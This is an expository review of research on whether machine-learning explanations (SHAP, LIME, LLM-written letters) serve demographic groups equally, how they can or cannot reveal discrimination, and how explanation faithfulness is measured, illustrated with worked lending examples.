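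In half of the main experiments, the model had to name the gender in a sentence. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Even when Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on these balanced pairs, more than 80% of runs showed a difference, and they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to it.

The difference in scores between genders could also come from the model. A model could solve this task by looking only for female words and answering "male" when it finds none. Deleting "she" would then reverse the answer, but deleting "he" would change nothing, so a test that deletes words would score the two genders differently even if the explainer were perfect. Dhaini and colleagues also noticed that, for a given model, different explainers often favoured the same gender on the faithfulness measures, which suggests that the model matters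 more than the explainer in determining which gender is served worse.

The gaps were less common when gender mattered less to the task. Sensitivity to small input changes differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 85% of runs on the paired sentences, but in 45% of runs on COMPAS records rewritten as text. For RoBERTa, the largest model, sensitivity did not differ significantly in any of the 30 COMPAS runs.

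A different kind of gap can arise when a language model puts an explainer's output into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five large language models to turn SHAP scores into letters for laypeople. The letters explained unfavourable decisions about 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked whether each letter correctly stated the three most important features, their values and the direction of their effects.

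The study found 19 significant gaps in faithfulness between groups or between versions of the prompt. Most came from errors that did not depend on group membership itself. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, however, gpt-4o-mini wrote that it counted against the employee, apparently on the assumption that employers value long experience. Because 53% of the women and 26% of the men were in this range, the letters correctly told only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, whether the most important feature counted for or against them. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees, and telling the model that the younger employees were older hardly changed its accuracy.

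None of the 19 gaps occurred in the two most faithful models, claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1, which gave the right direction for 98.6% and 94.4% of features. This suggests that better translation can remove the problem without special treatment of groups. But most comparisons had about 50 people in each group, too few to detect a gap of a few points.

The most faithful model also treated groups unequally in what it included. When claude-sonnet-4-6 was given the race of rejected law school applicants, its letters to 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants included a disclaimer that race or gender had played no part in the decision. These disclaimers took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when the model was not given their race. However, withholding protected attributes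 led gpt-4o-mini to misstate more facts about women, and the share of feature values it reported correctly fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

Training can also narrow gaps in plausibility. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes a language model trained to ignore clues to demographic groups and rely on the words people had marked as reasons. Its explanations matched human reasons better, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank. This result does not show that the explanations became equally faithful.

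### Why the gaps arise

One obvious possible reason why explanations are less faithful for some groups is that few of their members appear in the training data. The model may then learn little about them and behave erratically, which makes it hard for an explanation method to imitate. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) by training models on 20,000 simulated people, changing one property of the data at a time and measuring LIME's fidelity for each group.

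The shortage had surprisingly little effect in this simulation. When the neural network was not given people's group membership, the gap was 0.19 percentage points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. The same rule connected features to outcomes in both groups, so the network could learn about the smaller group from the larger one. A shortage can matter more in real data. In census data, increasing the worse-served group from 5% to 50% of the training data cut the gap for one version of logistic regression from 3.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

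Which training examples are missing can matter more than how many. Mhasawade and colleagues removed all the disadvantaged group's training records with low values of one feature, leaving records that covered only 20% of the range in the test data. The gap rose from 0.18 to 0.84 points, or to 4.46 if the network could use group membership. Training had not constrained the network's output in the empty region, so the output there could take a shape that LIME's straight line did not fit. LIME can make this worse if a group's values are bunched together, because it spreads the records it invents as widely as the whole training set.

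The gaps were by far the largest when the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between groups. When Mhasawade and colleagues increased that difference from moderate to high, the gap for one version of the neural network rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points, while the gap for logistic regression stayed below 0.6 points. Logistic regression applies nearly the same simple formula to everyone, and a linear explanation can approximate that formula. A neural network can learn a simple rule for one group and a more complicated one for another, in which case a simple explanation fits the first group better.

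The credit history example has the same cause, even though its model never uses group membership. The model needs two rules, and most of the people covered by the less common rule belong to the minority. With a million applicants instead of a thousand, the stand-in would still be wrong about 17% of them.

### When following the advice costs more

Perfectly faithful explanations can still leave one group worse off if its members find them harder to act on. A refused applicant's recourse cost is the least effort that would get her approved. Effort can mean money, time or the size of the changes to her record, and only changes she can make count.

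Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 50, and each $100 of debt paid off adds one point. Ten people apply from each of two groups, and the lender approves six from each, so the approval rates are equal. The refused applicants are not in equal positions:

| Group | Scores of refused applicants | Points needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48, 47, 46, 43 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | $400 |
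| Second | 40, 36, 34, 30 | 10, 14, 16, 20 | $1,500 |

All eight people could learn exactly what to do from a counterfactual explanation, but those in the second group would still have to pay almost four times as much. The dollar figures may understate the difference, since $1,500 is a greater burden on someone with a low income. An applicant with no debt left to pay off might instead have to wait years to build a longer employment record.

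Popoola and Sheppard credit Ustun and others (2019) and Gupta and others (2019) with measures that compare average recourse costs between groups. Such averages can mislead if they cover only refused applicants. Suppose two of the second group's approved applicants scored exactly 50, and the lender raises that group's cut-off to 51. The lender now refuses those two, who each need one point, and the four it had already refused each need one point more than before. The average cost for refused applicants falls from $1,500 to $1,100, although six people are worse off and nobody is better off. The average over everyone in the group, with a cost of zero for approved applicants, correctly rises from $600 to $660.

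Popoola and Sheppard attribute unequal burdens to a chain of causes that starts when a group has too few training examples. The model then represents the group's members poorly, which distorts the decision boundary and, in turn, the attributions, and these point people towards features that are harder to change. Because Popoola and Sheppard support different steps with different studies, the chain as a whole remains a hypothesis. Burdens can also be unequal when neither the model's boundary nor the explanations contain any error, as they are for the second group in the example. Advice designed to survive retraining can add to the inequality, because it demands extra changes that Ganesh and colleagues found weigh more on some groups than on others.

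### A proposed definition of fair explanations

Popoola and Sheppard's survey covers more than 300 publications and argues that the existing measures are partial versions of a single principle. Let E(X) be the explanation for a person with features X, let X_rel be her task-relevant features and let A be her protected attribute. Explanations are fair if

P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b)

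for every set S of possible explanations, every combination x of relevant features and every pair of groups a and b. In words, a lender could take everyone with the same debt, income and other relevant features, sort them by race, and find the same mix of explanations in each pile. The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies.

From this principle and the existing measures, Popoola and Sheppard derive five requirements, which they call axioms:

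| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people from different groups receive similar explanations |
| Counterfactual stability | A person's explanation stays nearly the same if only her protected attribute changes |
| Distributional parity | The overall mix of explanations is similar in every group |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on an explanation costs each group the same on average |
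| Epistemic accessibility | Every group is equally able to understand, contest and act on its explanations |

These go beyond the definition, and the third can conflict with it. In the credit history example, with an accurate explainer, 17% of the minority and 2% of the majority would learn that they were refused because a short history lowered their debt limit. This difference breaks distributional parity but satisfies the definition if credit history is a relevant feature, because people with the same debt and history receive the same explanation.

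Checking the definition is difficult because each real person has only one value of the protected attribute. EDiff, one of the survey's measures, changes the attribute in a person's record, leaves everything else the same and compares the two explanations. Popoola and Sheppard note that this change may not represent a real difference in group membership, since a person of another race might also have had a different postcode or credit history. They also argue that an auditor who can only query a model can never certify that it meets the definition.

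### Who decides what is relevant

Whether an explainer satisfies the definition depends on which features count as proxies. If credit history is a proxy for minority membership, the lender has to compare everyone with the same debt, whatever their history. Among people with debts of 35%, an accurate explainer would cite a short history to 85% of the minority and 10% of the majority, so it would fail. The stand-in with a single limit of 40% would pass because its explanation depends only on debt. It would also pass if history counted as a relevant feature instead of a proxy. An explainer with a 15-point fidelity gap can therefore satisfy the definition when an accurate one does not.

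Statistics alone cannot determine which features are proxies, because so many carry some information about group membership. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict membership much better than chance from the features in all four of their datasets. When they kept only the law school features that carried no information about race, their models gave every student the same prediction. Before the formula is applied, somebody has to make a legal and moral judgement about whether a lender may legitimately consider credit history despite its association with a group.

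A harder case is a model that uses group membership directly. Suppose the debt limit is 40% for the majority and 30% for the minority, regardless of credit history. Two applicants with debts of 35% and identical records would get different decisions, and accurate explanations would have to differ. Identical explanations would satisfy the definition, but at least one would be false. The applicant who was refused because of her race would then be less likely to find out.

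In a similar example from Popoola and Sheppard, two otherwise identical applicants are both approved, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. Here too, the unequal explanations accurately reflect unequal treatment, so the remedy is to change the model. Some methods in their survey do this by penalising differences between the groups' explanations during training. The definition therefore makes more sense as a requirement for a model and a faithful explainer together. An organisation that applied it to the explainer alone could meet it by making the explanations less accurate.

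### Unequal understanding

A lender's letters could be equally accurate for everyone and still serve some groups worse. An applicant who reads the language poorly, or who has never dealt with a bank, may not be able to tell from "debt-to-income ratio above 40%" what she has to do. Popoola and Sheppard's fifth axiom covers this, but they say that no existing measure captures it and that assessing it requires tests with people.

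Most of the available evidence concerns the explanations rather than their readers. Dhaini and colleagues found that in many runs the attributions spread importance over more words for one gender than for the other, which could make that gender's explanations harder to follow. Dai and colleagues caution that such a difference may be accurate, because a model can rely on more features for one group. In that case, shortening the group's explanations would make them easier to read but less faithful to the model.

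The wording of written explanations can also differ between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used eight measures of text to compare how language models justified decisions about people from different demographic groups. All eight differed significantly, with the largest differences in vocabulary complexity and in how tentative the wording was. If the test used absolute differences, which cannot fall below zero, ordinary variation between texts would alone make it significant, so the result needs a comparison with repeated justifications for the same group. The result also does not show that anyone found the more complex texts harder to understand.

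A direct test would give people from each group the same set of letters, ask which change would have reversed the decision, and compare how many answer correctly. Because everyone reads the same letters, a difference in the results could not come from the model or the explainer. A lender could then rewrite and retest the letters until the worst-served group could reliably say what to do next.

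## What explanations can show about discrimination

Whether explanations are fair is a separate question from whether they reveal an unfair model. A lender could explain its decisions in letters that every group understands equally well, even if its model discriminates. Many organisations assume that explanations reveal unfair models, or at least link explainability with fairness. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also discuss fairness, and the review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explanation methods strongly support fairness.

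Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined such claims in 175 articles and found much of the optimism misplaced. Many articles claimed "fairness" benefits without specifying a kind of fairness. Others treated any use of a protected attribute as unfair without giving a reason, or relied on explanations to show things they cannot. Auditors should be especially wary of articles that take a low score for a protected attribute as a guarantee that the groups fare equally, since according to Deck and colleagues a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, look for more specific uses at different stages of an AI system's life.

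### A score of zero and an 80-point gap

The district model shows why a low score for group membership isn't enough to rule out discrimination. The model ignores group membership, so with independent filling that feature scores 0 for every applicant. But the model refuses everyone in district D, and therefore refuses 90% of G's members and only 10% of other applicants. An auditor can find this gap without an explanation method, using only a list of decisions and each applicant's group.

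In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in census data. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and its average predictions for men and women differed by 19.3 percentage points. They retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex, which reduced the score for sex to zero. The gap fell only to 18.4 points, and the two models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The retrained model relied more on marital status and on a feature called "relationship", both proxies for sex.

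Group membership doesn't need a low SHAP score for the groups to have equal averages either. Suppose the lender replaces the district rule with a risk score that adds 20 points for living in D and subtracts 16 for belonging to G. The average is then 0.9 × 20 − 16 = 2 points in G and 0.1 × 20 = 2 points among other applicants, but group membership has a SHAP score of −8 for everyone in G and +8 for everyone else. Begley and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a correction to their original model to close the gap. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other features.

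In many places a lender could not lawfully adjust scores by group in this way, but Deck and colleagues point out that using a protected attribute can sometimes make a model fairer. For example, students who can afford coaching and repeat attempts get higher marks on standardised tests. The same mark may therefore predict different outcomes for different groups, and a model that ignores group membership cannot allow for this.

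Discrimination law also covers a model's outcomes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods* (El-Sharif, 2022) summarises a paper on European Union law that El-Sharif wrote with Daniel Vale and Muhammed Ali. Discrimination is direct when a decision uses a prohibited criterion such as race, and indirect when it uses a criterion that seems neutral but disadvantages a protected group. A district rule could be indirect discrimination, and finding out requires comparing outcomes between groups. Post-hoc explanations do not measure outcomes, so El-Sharif, Vale and Ali conclude that such explanations cannot show on their own that a model does not discriminate.

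The outcome gap doesn't settle whether the model discriminates either. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions in each group, and the district model fails it. Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates only among people who share certain legitimate features. If the district counts as a legitimate feature, the model passes, because it refuses everyone in D and accepts everyone else, whatever their group. Whether the district counts is a legal and moral judgement, as it was for credit history.

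### Dividing the gap among features

Attribution can help an auditor find out where a gap comes from. Begley and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the difference between groups instead of to one person's prediction. Their method amounts to taking each feature's average SHAP score in one group and subtracting its average in the other:

share of feature i = average of φ(i) in G − average of φ(i) outside G

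The shares add up to the gap because each person's SHAP scores add up to her output minus the background average, which cancels out.

In the district model with independent filling, the district scores 0.5 for people who live in D and −0.5 for people who don't. Its average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 in G and −0.4 outside it, so its share is 0.8, the entire gap. With conditional filling, the shares are different:

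| Method of filling in absent features | District's share | Group's share | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 points | 0 | 80 points |
| Conditional | 40 points | 40 points | 80 points |

A division like this could save an auditor much searching when a model has dozens of inputs. In the census experiment, marital status contributed more than any other feature to the original model's accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. A developer who knows both facts can ask whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra inequality.

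Begley and colleagues argue that nobody can hide unfairness by manipulating these shares, because the shares must add up to the gap. That is true of the total, which anyone with the decisions can calculate without Shapley values, but the division into shares depends on the filling method. They use independent filling because it is more common, although they call conditional filling more natural. The table shows that switching to conditional filling would move half the gap from the district's share to the group's.

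Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, also use Shapley values to measure unfairness and identify the features behind it. They add a statistical test that takes less time than repeatedly resampling the data. On the same census data, they find that age, working hours and marital status produce unfairness between men and women. They also extend the method to a wider family of formulas for sharing credit among features. They consider some of these more robust, but having more formulas gives an analyst more ways to divide the same gap.

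None of these divisions explains why the groups differ. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that splitting a gap among features ignores possible causal relationships between them. Members of G might live in D because they prefer it, or because landlords elsewhere turn them away. The district's share is 80 points in either case, but the lender's rule would be much harder to defend if landlords were turning them away.

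### When the lender chooses the explanation

An auditor who relies on the lender's attributions also has to consider the lender's interests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would prefer one that the applicant cannot use against it.

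Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can choose among several defensible explanations without falsifying anything. It controls the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the background data, all of which affect the result. Most of their illustrations use small public datasets.

In one example, they explained the same census prediction with four methods. One version of SHAP gave a high score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. A bank with that many to choose from could easily leave out the ones that mention sex, such as the earlier one in which a woman would have got her loan if she had been a man.

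The choice of model affects explanations even if a regulator prescribes the explanation method. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when they agreed on a patient. For a typical applicant in the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that made the same decision.

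The choice of background data also affects the attribution, as the district model showed. In an artificial example with two groups, Bordt and colleagues explained the same person's prediction twice, first with her own group as the background and then with the whole dataset. The attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to the other. An auditor should therefore check the background data before interpreting a score of 0 for group membership. If every background record comes from the applicant's own group, independent filling always produces that score, even if the model refuses people because of their group.

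These examples show that a lender can choose among explanations, but not how often it could hide a particular feature. Bordt and colleagues also claim more than they need to when they say there is no true reason for a complicated model's decision. The lender has an advantage because it chooses which question to answer, but a specific question, such as what would happen if this applicant had $1,000 less debt, usually has a determinate answer.

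Incentives make the problem worse. An experimental study by John-Mathews, cited by Deck and colleagues, found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose an unfair incident, because it attracts the least negative feedback. Bordt and colleagues write that a provider has reason to be truthful when it expects to deal with the same people repeatedly, since they would eventually stop trusting it if it lied. A bank may lack this reason when it refuses an applicant, because the two may never deal with each other again. Some providers may also give misleading explanations. Researchers have built models that used a protected attribute without their explanations revealing it.

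Bordt and colleagues accept that a regulator could remove some discretion by fixing the explanation method and its settings. For instance, researchers have found principled ways to set how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance, and simple checks can rule out methods that hardly respond to the model. But a regulator would find it hard to prescribe one background for every lender, and each lender would still choose its own model.

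Lenders could also be required to disclose their settings. An outsider with enough access could then repeat the calculation and catch an outright fabrication. Bordt and colleagues object that the outsider still couldn't say which of several reasonable settings is correct, but she may not need to know. If the district remains the largest contributor under ten reasonable settings, the lender's choice among them doesn't matter. If the largest contributor changes from one setting to another, she knows not to rely on any one of them.

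Independent testing is the strongest remedy. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations, which they call useless at that point, and test the decisions herself on records she has chosen. They are right about the lender's explanations, but it would be too strong to say the same of attribution in general. They also say that the examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods, and that what matters is who designs them. An examiner who has measured an 80-point gap could sensibly run SHAP herself to look for its sources.

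A readable model would make much of this unnecessary. Bordt and colleagues recommend one where society is unwilling to give the deployer any discretion, but they concede that they know of no research on how well readable models work when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A lender could still choose the most convenient of several equally accurate rule lists.

### An auditor who can only query the model

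In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard make the more general claim that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, which means that a model evaluates different groups by the same process. They say that for every explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive the same explanations. Their proof sketch uses the fact that two models can agree on every record the method queries and still differ on others.

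The basic point is sound. An auditor who finds no unequal treatment in a finite number of queries cannot rule it out elsewhere. But if she finds two applicants who differ only in group membership and get different decisions, she has evidence of unequal treatment even if the proposition is true.

The formal statement has a problem, though. Popoola and Sheppard define fairness here by the explanations that people receive, so two models that produce the same explanation for every person must either both meet that definition or both fail it. The statement makes sense only if "unfair" refers to how the model reaches its decisions, or if the auditor and the applicants receive different explanations.

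An auditor can also measure outcomes even when the proposition holds. If she queries the district model with the records of 100 randomly chosen applicants from each group, she will find refusal rates of about 90% and 10%, each with a standard error of three percentage points. This works only if her records resemble those of the real applicants and the lender lets her query the model it actually uses. Popoola and Sheppard's proof covers cases in which one of these conditions fails.

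Some of the survey's supporting citations are wrong. It describes the paper by Begley and colleagues as a healthcare study that found less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients. The paper's experiments use the census and COMPAS datasets to measure how much each feature contributes to gaps in outcomes. The survey repeatedly cites the paper as evidence that minorities receive worse explanations. One of those citations is for an early step in the survey's proposed chain from scarce training data to unequal burdens, so that step needs other evidence.

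The survey also cites Bordt and colleagues as showing that people can deliberately deceive SHAP and LIME, but they mainly argue that ordinary ambiguity gives a provider enough freedom without deception. The survey twice says that Anders and others proved an impossibility result in 2020, but elsewhere says that their paper contains specific constructions and no universal theorem. The proposition doesn't depend on these descriptions, because its basic point follows from the limits of querying.

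### What further access adds

An auditor can use records of past decisions to calculate refusal rates for the applicants the lender assessed. To compare these rates between groups, she needs to know each applicant's group, which the lender may not have recorded. She can also submit old applications to the model she is querying and compare its outputs with the recorded decisions, to check that it is the model in use.

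Equalised odds, another common definition of fairness, requires that people with the same eventual outcome have the same chance of approval in every group. Repayment records make it possible to compare mistakes between groups, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The district model is an extreme case because it refuses everyone in D, and so produces no evidence about whether people there are a bad risk.

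Training data can show how a gap arose. The auditor can check whether a group is missing from part of the data, whether the model was trained to reproduce earlier loan officers' decisions, and how closely each feature tracks group membership. *On Explaining Unfairness* describes methods that search for the set of training records whose removal would reduce unfairness most. These methods define the set by ranges of feature values, such as applicants under 25 with debts above 30% of income, so the auditor knows which records to inspect.

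With the training data and code, she can also retrain the model to see how much accuracy it would lose with a smaller gap. Begley and colleagues did this with several training methods. With one method, accuracy on the census data was 84.65% when they limited the gap between men and women to 10 percentage points, and 83.15% when they limited it to half a point. A lender with similar results would find it hard to argue that accuracy required a large gap.

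An auditor with access to the model itself doesn't need the assumption behind Popoola and Sheppard's proposition. She can see which inputs the model takes, and if the model is a short list of rules, she can read how it treats every possible applicant. The weights of a large neural network are much harder to interpret, so she would still depend heavily on tests. Bordt and colleagues also warn that an examiner may lack the resources to run all the tests that full access permits.

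Even with access to the model, an auditor who changes the group in an applicant's record may not capture what would be different if the applicant had really belonged to that group. The applicant might have lived elsewhere or earned a different income, and estimating those differences requires assumptions from outside the model about how group membership affects people's lives.

### Whether people notice unfair decisions

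Readers may miss evidence of discrimination even when an explanation contains it. Deck and colleagues cite experiments by Binns and others and by Dodge and others in which certain types of explanation helped people recognise unfairness, though the results depended strongly on the setting. They also quote Starke and others, who report that perceived fairness decreased when explanations helped people understand a biased distribution.

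Other results are less encouraging about whether explanations help people detect discrimination. Angerschmid and others found that explanations could increase trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario had led participants to expect an unfair model. Shulner-Tal and others found that people's ratings depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable, and that they tended to call unfavourable outcomes unfair whatever explanation they received.

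Many of these studies measure how fair people think a model is, not whether they can identify an unfair one. Suppose 60% of participants object to a biased model and 30% to an unbiased one. If explanations reduce these figures to 40% and 10%, both models will seem fairer, but the difference will still be 30 points. Explanations improve detection only if they widen that difference. Deck and colleagues similarly argue that the goal should be for people to regard a system as fair only when it is.

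Attributions may be a poor tool for detecting discrimination, even when used carefully. Deck and colleagues cite work by Schoeffer and others that found LIME and SHAP unreliable for helping people correct unfair outcomes. A reader who looks for the protected attribute in the list of attribution scores will approve the district model and object to the risk score that gives both groups the same average.

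Legal training may not be enough to solve these problems. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several types of explanation for a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. They concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information, and discussed problems that can arise because lenders and applicants want different things. The sample is small, but the participants worked on AI and law, so ordinary applicants would probably find it even harder to spot discrimination. Giving applicants the refusal rate for each group alongside the explanation of their own decision would at least let them see any difference between groups.

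## Measuring faithfulness by removing or changing features

An auditor who uses SHAP to trace an 80-point gap to its sources needs the SHAP scores to be faithful to the model. Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a neural network's output, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly. They remove the features listed as important in an explanation, run the model again and check whether the output changes. For example, if a lender's explanation attributes an applicant's high estimated risk to her debt, replacing the debt with an ordinary value should lower the estimate. Researchers can run this test in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same explanation.

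### Two tests of a one-word explanation

In 2020, DeYoung and others proposed two tests for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Let f(x) be the score that a model gives its predicted class for the text x, and let R be the words that the explanation picks out. The two measures are

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)
comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

If R contains everything the model needs, the model gives R alone nearly the same score as the whole text, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. If the prediction depends on R, removing R lowers the score, so high comprehensiveness is good.

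Suppose a model gives a text a score of 0.5 if it contains word A or word B, and adds 0.4 if it also contains word C. C adds nothing if the text contains neither A nor B. A text with all three words scores 0.9.

| Explanation | Score with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
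| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency because C has no effect on its own. C is the better one by comprehensiveness because B has the same effect as A, so removing A changes nothing. Real texts often contain such redundancy. If a reviewer calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", a model may well give the same prediction with either word missing.

Longer explanations don't resolve the conflict. Naming A and C gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, while naming A and B gives 0.4 and 0.9. Only an explanation that names all three words gets the best possible result on both measures, but it is useless because it names every word in the text.

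### Testing a whole list of scores

Methods such as SHAP and LIME give every feature a number, so a test can also check whether the numbers are right. Infidelity, which Yeh and others introduced in 2019, measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output:

infidelity = average over I of [ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

φ is the list of scores, I is the change that the tester subtracts from the input, and φ·I multiplies each feature's score by its change and adds up the results. Lower values of the measure are better. In the word example, each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so I contains a 1 for every word the tester removes.

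The tester's choice of which changes to average over can reverse the ranking of the words. If the tester removes only one word at a time, the output falls by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, so the scores 0, 0 and 0.4 have an infidelity of zero. Those scores imply that A and B don't matter, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. If the tester instead gives equal weight to all seven ways of removing one or more words, the scores with the lowest infidelity are about 0.29 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.24 for C, which makes C the least important word.

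Sarpong and Commey note that Yeh and others derived a general formula, equivalent to a least-squares regression, for the scores that minimise infidelity. Each way of changing the features therefore has its own ideal explanation, and an explainer that makes similar changes internally has an advantage.

Deletion and insertion curves, from Petsiuk and others in 2018, test only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features from the input in order of importance and plots the output after each step. A good order makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty input, such as a heavily blurred photograph, and adds the features in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so the area should be large.

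These curves can also disagree. The table compares two orders for the word example and uses the average output as a simple measure of the area:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.475 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.575 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.575 |

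An explanation scores better on deletion if it lists both of the interchangeable words early, because the output drops sharply only when both are removed. It scores better on insertion if it lists C immediately after the first of them.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Like SHAP, all these measures can run the model on off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph full of grey squares or a loan application that combines an average debt with six missed payments. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because important evidence was lost. Sarpong and Commey credit Hooker and others with showing in 2019 that this effect alone can make an attribution method look faithful.

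Hooker and others proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of each image, blanks out a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked ones, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen blanks during training, they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. The tester then compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with the same percentage of pixels blanked out at random. If the attribution method found the important pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy much more than removing random ones. A companion test, KAR, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether a new network can learn from them.

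ROAR takes a lot of computation because every combination of attribution method and percentage needs its own network. Testing six methods at five percentages takes 30 new networks, plus five more for the random comparison. A more serious weakness is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. If a lender's model uses only debt, but missed payments nearly always rise with debt, a model retrained without debt can use missed payments and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that debt was unimportant, though it was the only feature the original model used. ROAR measures how much information the data lose, which is useful to know but differs from faithfulness.

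Retraining can also let the network use the shape of the removed area as a clue. If an attribution method highlights the outline of a dog, the blanked-out area is shaped like a dog, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Rong and others raised this objection in 2022 and proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours to make the outline harder to see. ROAD then runs the original network without retraining it.

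Better filling-in has its own drawback. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow. If the tester removes the snow and has an image generator fill the gap, the generator will probably paint more snow, so the prediction won't change and the explanation will look wrong. If an unfaithful explanation highlights the dog, the generator may replace the dog with snow, giving the network more of the evidence it uses. Picard and colleagues direct this objection at generated images, but it also applies to ROAD when the tester removes part of an evenly snowy background, because the neighbouring pixels are snow too.

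The district model shows the same problem in tabular data. For a refused applicant from group G, the district's comprehensiveness depends on the replacement, just as its SHAP score depended on the background data. It is 0.5 if the tester draws the new district from all applicants and 0.1 if the tester draws it from members of G. Drawing from G produces the most realistic records, but it makes the only feature the model uses seem almost unimportant.

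### How the replacement changes the ranking of methods

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement affects comparisons between attribution methods. Using ResNet50, a standard image network, they computed deletion curves for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. They did this with 11 kinds of replacement, including random noise, a single colour, the average of the surrounding area and a version of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it. Results were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, a different type of network.

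They also prove that the problem occurs even with a linear model. Replacing features with zero gives the best deletion score to Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers one region at a time) and RISE (which averages the outputs for many random masks). Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the features instead gives the best score to the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

The earlier risk score of 0.2 × debt + 3 × missed payments shows why. Setting a feature to zero changes the score by exactly its Gradient × Input value, which was 9 for debt and 3 for missed payments, so this test ranks debt first. Adding the same small amount to either feature changes the score in proportion to that feature's gradient, so this second test ranks missed payments first. Han and colleagues had found the same kind of bias in their own tests.

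The insertion ranking was much steadier across the 11 replacements, on 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness comes from a fault. They measured how unusual each image was by the distance between the network's internal response to it and the response to the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were fairly normal by this measure. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so it mainly rewards methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise, and its steady ranking may not show which explanations are most faithful.

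No existing replacement did well at both removing information and keeping images normal. The more information a replacement removed, the more unusual the image became. The network still confidently predicted a class for most images with nothing left in them. A network may treat a grey rectangle as evidence for some object, even though it looks like missing information to a person.

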